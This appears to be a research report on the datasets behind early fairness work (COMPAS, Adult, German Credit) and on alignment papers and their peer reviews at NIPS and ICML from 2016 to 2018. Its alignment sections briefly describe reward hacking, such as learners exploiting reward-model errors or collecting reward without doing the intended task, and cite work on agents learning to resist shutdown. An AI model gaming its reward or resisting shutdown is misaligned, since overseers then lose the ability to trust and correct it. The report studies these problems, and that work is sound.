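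The mistake doesn't affect the false positive rates, because those depend only on people without a new arrest and all 998 had one. The false negative rates barely change, since the extra people had similar scores to the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, but correcting the mistake lowers the positive predictive values that Northpointe emphasised, from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Northpointe had used the same file for its reply and missed the error too.

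The correction also does not remove the conflict between the two criteria. The share of defendants with a new arrest falls from 51% to 43% among Black defendants and from 39% to 30% among white defendants. The ratio of false positive rates implied by Chouldechova's identity rises slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.7.

Other errors are harder to correct. ProPublica checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75% matched a score to the wrong criminal record. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that the two-year window is too long for a pretrial tool, because an arrest after the case closes calls for a new assessment and doesn't test the old one. They also suspect that the file leaves out many people who stayed in jail, who may have had the highest scores.

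### Arrests are not crimes

The dataset's most serious fault is that its label records who was arrested again, whereas a court wants to know who will commit another crime. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so the gap between rearrest and reoffending can depend on race.

Using arrest records to measure reoffending can make a perfect prediction look biased. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the police arrest 40 of them in the first group and 25 in the second. A perfect prediction would flag the 50 reoffenders in each group. Measured against the arrest records, its false positive rate would be 17% in the first group (10 of the 60 people not arrested) and 33% in the second (25 of 75). Changing the prediction to equalise these rates would make it less accurate.

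Arrests also distort the features. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who observed that three past arrests meant little for a Black man there, because the police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. The same record was a sign of something much worse for a white man. Nobody has a reliable record of actual crimes to correct such data. Bao and colleagues therefore advise against using COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods, and recommend well-designed simulations for papers that only need an example.

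They blamed the conference system for much of the overuse. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in reply to reviewers, so they use whatever free dataset includes people and demographic labels. Leaving out a dataset that earlier papers used can also get a paper rejected. Some authors knew so little about the setting that they treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want, because it was the positive label.

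The need to compare results with earlier work makes it hard to stop using COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticism of the dataset but uses it because the paper improves on a method that others had tested on the same data.

### Adult and the $50,000 line

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from the US Current Population Survey and donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. Its origins are better than those of COMPAS, because trained interviewers collected the answers from a sample designed to represent the population, and the Census Bureau documented the variables. But about 7% of the rows have missing values, and people tend to under-report their income in such surveys. Fabris and colleagues also see little social use in predicting who earns more than $50,000.

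The $50,000 income threshold turned out to be the main problem. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the data to the original survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 people and their exact incomes. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

A model that always predicts "no" is therefore right about nearly nine women in ten. A logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. In most applications, models do worse for disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd dataset for studying the problem.

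With exact incomes, Ding and colleagues could set the income threshold anywhere between about $6,000 and $70,000 and repeat the usual experiments. They tried three kinds of method: "Learning Fair Representations" from 2013, the post-processing method from 2016 and the reductions method from 2018. Achieving demographic parity or equality of opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the remaining gap in true positive rates, which equality of opportunity requires to be closed, grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, there were so few positive cases that the methods were hard to compare on equality of opportunity.

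### German Credit and the missing sex variable

German Credit is the oldest and smallest of the three. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had already used it in their 2008 paper on discrimination-aware data mining. It leaves out applicants who were refused a loan. Bad loans also make up 300 of its 1,000 records, a far higher share than the bank had, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release.

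The original release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, sets the cost of accepting a bad customer at five times the cost of refusing a good one. At that ratio, a bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Because the sample overrepresents defaults, a model trained on it without adjustment will overestimate that chance and refuse too many people.

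The original documentation also has serious mistakes. It reverses the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. This hardly affects an algorithm, because the two values are still distinct. A mistake in the column that combines sex with marital status matters much more for fairness research. The documentation presents every value in that column as applying to one sex only, but one value covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data.

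In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset. Ten of them reported results by sex or gender, although the two groups they compared do not correspond to men and women.

### Small groups and unreported choices

Simson and colleagues studied 280 experiments in 142 publications, most of which Fabris and colleagues had already collected. They found that researchers often removed the smallest minorities from the data before testing whether a method was fair.

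COMPAS has six racial categories. Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used it and could determine how 59 of them handled these categories. Only one kept all six, while 38 discarded some groups and 20 merged groups. Of the 59, 53 ended up with just two groups, such as Black and white or Black and "other". Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. These groups are so small that any estimate of their error rates would be very uncertain, but dropping them hides the difficulty that a court or bank would face in practice.

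Choices like these can also decide which method looks fairest. Simson and colleagues showed this with Bank Marketing, a dataset about telephone sales of deposits at a Portuguese bank. Nine articles had used seven different versions of it, which differed, for example, in whether they treated age or marital status as the protected attribute, or in where they divided ages. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The average rank correlation between versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.75 for predictive performance but 0.04 for equalized odds, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another.

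Readers often can't tell which version of a dataset a paper used. Half of the prediction experiments lacked a full list of the features used in the model, and only 39% of all the experiments had source code available.

Results on COMPAS also depend on chance in training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on the dataset and found that their error rates for each group varied widely. Combining the models left a gap in false positive rates between groups of only about 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than many papers report. Experiments that compare only a few models may therefore reflect chance as much as unfairness.

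### Which results from 2016 to 2018 hold up

The theorems hold regardless of the data. Demonstrations that something can happen are also fairly safe from flaws in the datasets, since one real dataset is enough to show, for example, that fairness gerrymandering can occur.

Claims about how much accuracy models lose when they are made fairer are much weaker. Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 finding that this loss is usually small is based partly on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest that the Adult result depends heavily on an unusually high income threshold. Small differences between methods on these datasets are even less reliable because the rankings change easily.

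The gap in false positive rates in the COMPAS data is real and remains after Barenstein's correction, but it describes only errors in predicting arrests. Any result that depends on the rate of new arrests, including calibration, should be recalculated if it came from the uncorrected file.

### What replaced them

Ding and colleagues released a replacement for Adult with their critique. Their software package, Folktables, builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey that people must answer by law. The first release had five tasks, with data for every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The national figures for 2018 show how much harder some tasks are than others:

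| Task | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance, among people on low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

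The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, but that threshold is much less extreme relative to 2018 incomes, and researchers can choose a different one.

The first experiments showed that a single dataset supports few general conclusions. Adjusting thresholds for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by close to five in others. A model that achieved parity in one state often failed to achieve it in another. Results varied less over time. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in approval rates hardly changed.

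More data did not close the gaps either. In the rebuilt 1994 data, an ordinary model's true positive rate was 11.5 points lower for Black people than for white people. In the 2018 data, with about 1.6 million people, the difference was 14.8 points. Better data can bring errors close to zero in face recognition, because the picture shows the correct answer. But age, education and occupation do not determine a person's income, so a model that predicts income from them will still make some errors, and its designers have to decide how to distribute those errors across groups.

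Ding and colleagues also conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on their datasets. Cruz and Hardt's large comparison later supported this.

Researchers adopted Folktables quickly. Its adoption was the one clear change in data practices that Simson and colleagues found when they checked papers from 2023. But the dataset covers only the United States and contains no actual decisions by banks, employers or courts.

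The old datasets are still used alongside it. Jiang and Dobriban used COMPAS in 2025, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it in a case study. Narla's 2026 tests included the law school data, which was the sixth most popular dataset in the survey by Fabris and colleagues.

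## How much alignment research reached the main tracks in the same years?

NIPS and ICML published at least seven alignment papers in their main tracks from 2016 to 2018, compared with about 40 on fairness. NIPS published at least one of the alignment papers in 2016, at least three in 2017 and at least two in 2018, and ICML published at least one in 2018. Most of the alignment papers addressed how a machine can learn a goal that nobody knows how to write down correctly.

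### Teaching a robot what you want

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* scores what the learner does, and the learner looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total. Writing a good reward function is hard. If a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well, so nobody has to write it by hand.

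In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. The first is that a robot that adopts a person's reward function may end up trying to get coffee for itself instead of making it for the person. Designers can fix this by having the robot maximise the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

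They therefore described alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the two players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person values. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with a range of possibilities for θ and narrows it down by watching the person.

Their example is about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better:

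| The person makes | Reward | The robot then makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is worth more by itself, but it misleads the robot, which learns only that the person prefers staples and not how weak the preference is. Making one of each gives up 0.02 at the start but gains the person about 4 in total. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

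Games in which players know different things are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only hidden information, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the calculation assumes that both players can follow a strategy agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality" when one player is a person.

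Their experiment used a robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstration also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. Because software produced both kinds of demonstration, the result doesn't show how people behave.

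A follow-up at ICML 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did involve people, who chose ingredients while a robot tried to work out which recipe they had in mind. They succeeded more often with a robot based on the cooperative game than with one using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred working with it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One participant had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly, which suggests that people teach without being asked to.

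### Learning a goal from comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like ours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people only to recognise good behaviour. The team came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and their system ran three processes at the same time:

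1. The learner acts and adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that the two can't be compared.
3. A *reward model*, a separate neural network, adjusts its predicted rewards to fit the answers.

The reward model links rewards to answers with a formula that also underlies chess ratings. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

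P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives 73%. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the figure to 71%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

With 700 comparisons, the new method nearly matched a learner that could see the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program answered according to the true reward, it did slightly better than that learner. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, it learned most of the seven games to some extent but failed to finish the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard learner that used the real score, because people gave credit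 for any progress towards overtaking a car.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. On the standard tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of the feedback. Each robotics result with human feedback came from a single run.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the learner earned reward without achieving the rest. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

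The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues reported in the conference version that people judged only about 0.1% of the learner's interactions. One Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the human effort further would not have saved much.

### A written goal as evidence

Designers often write a reward function that leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagined an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

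Their solution is to treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and to ask what she could have learned from her own tests. Suppose the true goal gives the features of a situation the weights w, and she writes the weights v instead. The probability that she would write v is proportional to

e^(β × w·φ),

where φ describes the behaviour that v produced in the test environment, and β expresses how good she is at writing reward functions. She is therefore likely to write any function that led to good behaviour in her tests. There was no lava there, so her function is equally good evidence for a goal in which lava is harmless and for one in which it is terrible.

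In an invented example, reaching the target is worth 10 and every step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses lava, while a detour takes 8. Crossing lava might cost nothing or it might cost 6, with equal probability:

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that took the written function literally would expect 6 and cross the lava. Even a robot that accounted for the uncertainty would cross if it maximised the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning, which here means choosing the route with the better worst case. The drawback is that the robot also takes the detour when the unfamiliar terrain is harmless.

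The exact calculation requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward function the designer might have written, so they used approximations. On a small test grid called Lavaland, their robot did much better than one that followed the written reward literally, and it avoided lava even when its designer had not built a lava detector. It also coped with a form of *reward hacking*, in which a learner collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors that had always agreed during testing later disagreed about some squares. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while theirs went to a target that both identified.

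The conference record lists *Inverse Reward Design* as an oral presentation, one of that year's 40 full talks, so an alignment paper could do better than narrowly pass review.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), published at the same conference, also cited the danger of unsafe AI that pursues a badly specified goal. Watching a person do one task leaves their goal uncertain, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh considered a machine that does a series of tasks for someone and is corrected when it acts in a way the person would not have. They asked how few corrections it could manage with.

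### Preferences and demonstrations together

At NeurIPS 2018, another team from DeepMind and OpenAI presented *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which addressed two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. Each comparison provides very little information, and a learner that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. The team first trained the learner to imitate an expert's games, then improved it with a reward model based on comparisons.

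They tested this on nine Atari games. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven games and was clearly better than human players in two, without training on the game's score. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things correctly before scoring, comparisons alone led to no progress.

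Combining the two kinds of feedback did not always help. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the learner much worse than imitation alone, unless the system also automatically generated comparisons that preferred the expert's clips to the learner's. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert was a rather poor player. Most runs used a program instead of a human judge. Ibarz and colleagues also reported cases where the learner exploited errors in the reward model.

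"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents", a more pessimistic paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann at the same conference, proved a limit on inferring goals from behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Both explanations fit the moves, and they showed that choosing the simplest one does not reliably pick the right one. Inferring goals therefore also requires some assumption, from outside the observed behaviour, about how people make mistakes.

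### Workshops, preprints and other conferences

Much of the best-known alignment work of these years never appeared in either main track. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, gave the field much of its vocabulary, including the terms "side effects" and "reward hacking", which "Inverse Reward Design" used a year later. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), a set of small test environments for such problems, and "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) were also preprints. The 2018 paper defined the alignment problem as creating agents that act as their user intends, and proposed learned reward models as a way to solve it.

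Papers like these set out problems and plans, so they would have fit poorly at a conference that asked for significant new results. Others concerned systems that did not exist yet. In a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor (2016) called for methods that would still work on far more capable systems and would provide guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. Taylor acknowledged that these requirements might look extreme for the machine learning of the day.

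Other alignment papers went to smaller conferences. "Safely Interruptible Agents", about training a system so that it doesn't learn to resist shutdown, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016.

At NIPS itself, the long-term questions first came up as a topic for debate. A 2015 symposium on the effects of machine learning on society included a panel on when general AI might arrive and another on research priorities. Krakovna (2015), who helped organise the discussion, described it in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, but agreed that someone should work on long-term safety. Shane Legg of DeepMind suggested specific topics, such as making systems interruptible. Cynthia Dwork, a founder of fairness research, also spoke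 at the symposium.

CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, co-sponsored the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS 2016, partly to give safety research a place to publish. The workshop had 29 papers and five organisers, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was in the main track that week. In 2017 the conference hosted the workshop Aligned Artificial Intelligence, where Leike's talk *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) covered the subject of his main-track paper with Christiano. As in fairness research, some of the same people took part in both the workshops and the main track.

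### What counts as an alignment paper?

*AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers from the conference as relevant to long-term safety, two from the main track and four from workshops. The workshop share, 67%, is close to the 71% for fairness papers at NIPS in 2017, though six papers are too few for a precise comparison.

The list also shows how much the count depends on the definition of alignment research. Only three of the six came from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, while CSER describes all 29 of that workshop's papers as work in AI safety. Krakovna was selecting highlights, but much of the workshop also dealt with the reliability of existing systems. The second main-track paper she listed, "Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes", is a borderline case. It describes a learner that explores an unknown environment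 without getting into situations it can't reverse. This would matter for a very capable system, but it also matters for any robot that could get stuck.

Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, used a stricter rule for their collection of research on the safety of transformative AI. They left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it without concern about such systems, which excludes most work on adversarial examples. By contrast, a Deep Safety blog post that the Future of Life Institute republished names adversarial examples and interpretability as problems that matter for both current and future systems.

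On a narrow definition, which also leaves out the safe-exploration paper, the known alignment papers compare with the earlier fairness counts as follows:

| Conference | Alignment papers, at least | Fairness papers |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 1 | up to 4 |
| NIPS 2017 | 3 | 10 |
| ICML 2018 | 1 | at least 11 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 2 | 16 |

The fairness figures for NIPS come from searching titles, while the alignment figures come from identifying individual papers. A complete search would probably find more alignment papers, but it would have to find a great many to close the gap in 2018.

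Counting work on adversarial examples as safety research would nearly close the gap with fairness at ICML. The 2018 proceedings contain at least eight papers on the subject, including "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", "Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" and the joint winner of the best-paper award. Including them, safety had at least nine papers and fairness had eleven. But most researchers in that area were concerned with the security of existing image classifiers, so their success does not show that reviewers had accepted alignment as a topic, and the count without these papers is a better test of that.

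The alignment field was also small. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers from 2019 across all venues, including preprints. NeurIPS alone had 114 fairness papers that year, counting its workshops. Riedel and Deibel's database is less complete for authors outside the main safety organisations, and the published analysis doesn't separate NeurIPS from other venues, so it is of little use for studying individual conferences. Still, a field that small could not have filled as much of the main tracks as fairness did, even if reviewers had favoured both equally.

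Much alignment research also appeared in forms that no conference would have considered, such as blog posts. The database contains fewer technical papers from 2020 than from 2019, but more items overall from 2020 when blog posts and other web content are counted. Riedel and Deibel warned against reading much into either change, because recent papers were harder to find and they had selected blog posts haphazardly.

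### Since 2018

Learning from comparisons later became a standard part of training language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, published at NeurIPS in 2022 with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike among its authors, had people compare written answers instead of clips of robots. People ranked the answers, a reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model was trained to score well on the reward model. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT was trained with nearly the same method.

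Alignment papers later received awards at both conferences. "Direct Preference Optimization", which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, was a runner-up for the outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2023. In 2024 ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", which was motivated by the problem of supervising future systems that know more than their supervisors. It tested whether a judge who lacks the relevant information can find the truth by listening to two better-informed models argue for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

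In the talk *AGI Safety*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI says that from 2016, problems that had been theoretical became more concrete, major AI companies set up safety or alignment teams, and academic machine learning researchers took more interest.

Researchers are also still refining the 2017 approach for robots and games. Older methods learn from comparisons of short segments but apply the result one step at a time, which can mislead the learner. *PAWS* (2026) learns from the same kind of comparisons but improves the policy on whole segments. *SP3O* (2026) drops the reward model and uses people's preferences to estimate directly how much better one segment is than another.

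Alignment's current share of the main tracks is harder to establish, because there doesn't seem to be a published count of alignment papers at NeurIPS or ICML for 2025 or 2026. The AI Index's count of 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 covers too broad a category to stand in for one. Stanford HAI now divides responsible AI into more than a dozen dimensions, with separate entries for security, safety and robustness but none for alignment. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that the wider field of AI safety was growing fast but was still a very small part of AI research.

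## What did reviewers write about fairness papers and about alignment papers?

Reviewers of fairness papers often said the problem was important, and several excused modest technical work because they valued the idea. Reviewers of alignment papers mostly treated them as contributions to robotics or reinforcement learning, and many didn't mention safety.

NIPS published the anonymous reviews of the papers it accepted, so reviews of fairness and alignment papers can be compared directly. A sample of twelve fairness papers from 2016 to 2018 has 45 reviews, and the known alignment papers at the conference in those years have 22.

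### Six opinions on equality of opportunity

Four of the six reviewers of the paper by Hardt and colleagues described fairness as an important or increasingly acute problem, and none asked why it mattered. One expert thought the paper's definition of fairness was so simple that it seemed obvious in retrospect. This reviewer also liked the incentive the definition gave decision makers to learn more about protected groups, and the paper's mix of a new definition, a method, theorems and data. Another reviewer called the paper "one for the books" and recommended a full talk, but it was accepted as a poster.

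The most common substantive objection was that the method takes the labels as correct even when they are biased. One reviewer gave the example of hiring, where biased past decisions become the labels. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still considered this a major flaw but supported the paper because it would inspire further research. A second reviewer made the same point about labels and also disliked the weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, because it allows a bank to treat people from different groups differently when they would default.

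Two other reviewers raised problems that researchers studied years later. One asked whether it was fair to limit accuracy for every group to what is possible for the group that is hardest to predict. This is called levelling down, and Tomar measured it in 2025. The other reviewer, an expert, pointed out that legal scholars and ProPublica had already compared error rates between groups. This reviewer was also "a little torn" because the paper did not test its method against existing ones. Cruz and Hardt published a large comparison of such methods in 2023. The paper was accepted even though its reviewers had noticed several of its main weaknesses.

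Fairness was still unfamiliar to many people at the conference. The reviewer with the hiring example wrote that the concept was "not known to the typical NIPS reader" and asked that the abstract explain it. The poster page for Hardt and colleagues' paper had keywords such as privacy, game theory and learning theory but none about fairness, which suggests that the conference had no such category yet. A year later, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues listed *Counterfactual Fairness* under "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency".

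### Too simple for NIPS?

The two other fairness papers from 2016 received very different reviews. The six reviewers of Joseph and colleagues' paper on fair bandit learning treated it almost entirely as learning theory. They checked the proofs and asked how the performance lost to fairness depends on the number of options. Only one remarked on the practical importance of fairness, and nobody asked for experiments. Their main complaint was that Joseph and colleagues had submitted a second, overlapping paper on the simpler case without individual features. Two reviewers suggested merging the two papers, and the published paper covers both cases.

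The word-embedding paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues addressed an easily understood social problem but used much simpler mathematics. One of its five reviewers called stereotypes in embeddings a "timely and important issue". Another found the results interesting but thought the method too straightforward for NIPS. A third also thought the technical contribution was limited and wanted more analogies and a test in a real language application. A fourth pointed out that stereotypes differ between cultures and that all the people who judged the analogies were American.

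Part of the work in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" seems to have been redone after the reviews. One reviewer mentioned a fall in stereotyped analogies from 44.3% to zero, but the published paper reports a fall from 19% to 6%. The same reviewer suggested averaging over several word pairs to find the gender direction, and the published method combines ten.

### Papers accepted for their ideas

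From 2017, several reviewers openly recommended accepting fairness papers for their concepts. One reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* (NIPS, 2017) wrote that its definition was more convincing than its algorithm, and its algorithm more convincing than its experiments. The reviewer recommended acceptance but asked what would happen if the causal assumptions were wrong or the data contained measurement errors. A second gave it a weak accept as a "concept" paper but complained that such a paper should be clearer. The third thought the definition matched people's idea of fairness better than earlier definitions did.

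NIPS (2017) also accepted "Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning". One reviewer complained that it had no experiments, not even on synthetic data, although other fairness papers had them. Another warned that a valid causal model can be hard to build, but saw an advantage in making researchers state their assumptions. "When Worlds Collide", also reviewed at NIPS (2017), checks fairness under several causal models at once. One reviewer called it incremental and could not think of a realistic setting in which anyone would have the fully specified models it needs. The other two reviewers considered the theory or the problem important.

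The clearest case of leniency was a review of *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (NIPS, 2017). The paper borrows a criterion from economics under which no group would prefer the treatment the model gives another group. The reviewer wrote that the paper's contribution to "core CS" (computer science) was "not huge" but did not see this as a problem, since researchers still understood fairness in machine learning poorly.

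Two reviewers of *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (NeurIPS, 2018) valued its concept more than its technique. The paper examines when collecting more data would narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. One reviewer thought this approach was more practical than most fairness methods because collecting data is less controversial and raises fewer legal problems.

The third reviewer objected to the word "discriminatory". The reviewer argued that a model predicting who will become a professional quarterback makes more mistakes about men than about women, since no woman has played in that position, but that this isn't discrimination. The reviewer offered to raise the paper's score to 8 if the authors used a neutral word such as "disparities". The authors defended their wording in their reply, which disappointed the reviewer.

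### Fairness papers that other fairness papers had anticipated

Reviewers were less lenient when a paper overlapped with earlier fairness research. In 2017, one reviewer of a paper by Pleiss and colleagues found its results on calibration unsurprising because Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown the basic conflict. The other two reviewers called the topic important and praised the paper.

By 2018, reviewers had more earlier work to compare fairness papers with. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (NeurIPS, 2018) trains models to meet an approximate version of equality of opportunity. Its four reviewers wrote little about why fairness matters. One asked how the method differed from a paper at the previous year's conference. Another criticised the paper's novelty and its treatment of earlier research, and a third wanted a comparison with more flexible models.

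*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (NeurIPS, 2018) splits the gap measured by equalized odds into parts with different causes. All three reviewers considered unfairness important, but that was no longer enough to justify a new definition. One doubted that the paper was new enough, and another asked why anyone should want to limit each part separately.

### Alignment read as robotics

The abstract of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, begins with the claim that autonomous systems need to share people's values to be helpful and safe. None of the paper's four reviewers used the term "value alignment". They discussed the work as a model of how a robot learns from a person, which fits the paper's keywords: preference learning, game theory and active learning.

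Reviewers had mixed views of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One wanted real data to show that the model works in practice. Another liked the general framework but found the theory straightforward and some proofs imprecise. A third thought the theory shallow and asked for more explanation of why the game was interesting. This reviewer came closest to discussing the paper's larger aim, by asking for more on the comparison with King Midas, who regretted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. The fourth doubted the contribution as a whole and thought one proof was either wrong or unclear.

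"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al.) had stronger experiments, but two of its three reviewers saw little new in it. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods to harder tasks. The other hesitated to accept a paper whose main advance was applying neural networks to a known approach. They were right that earlier work had already used learning from preferences, but the larger scale turned out to matter a great deal for later language models. The third reviewer called the problem important and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention.

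The sceptical reviewer also wondered how a learner trained on artificial comparisons could outperform one that saw the true reward. The supportive reviewer suggested that human judges may prefer a clip because it shows a promising position, not only because of the reward in the clip itself, so human comparisons could guide the learner better than the true reward does. None of the reviewers mentioned safety.

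None of the three reviewers of "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (Ibarz et al.) mentioned it either. They judged the paper as work on imitation learning, and asked whether a program with access to the true score can stand in for a human judge. One noticed that the learned reward sometimes favored different behavior than the game's real score did, a mismatch central to alignment research, and called this a potentially serious problem with the method.

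### When reviewers saw the larger aim

Reviewers received "Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more warmly. One wrote that it offered a new view of "the value alignment problem" and accepted its small artificial tests as a proof of concept, but hoped for a more realistic test. Another called it "a highly relevant topic for the NIPS audience" but found the central derivation confusing, and raised the score after the authors explained it. The third asked for a clearer illustration of reward hacking, such as a racing car that earns a high reward for cutting corners or driving over people.

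"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Amin et al.) had no experiments, and only one of its three reviewers suggested adding any. Another noted that the unknown goal could include norms, preferences and safety. The third valued the theory but found the introduction's examples "a little too 'strong AI'" to show how the algorithms would work. That complaint was about clarity, but it was the closest any of the 22 reviews came to objecting to discussion of future systems.

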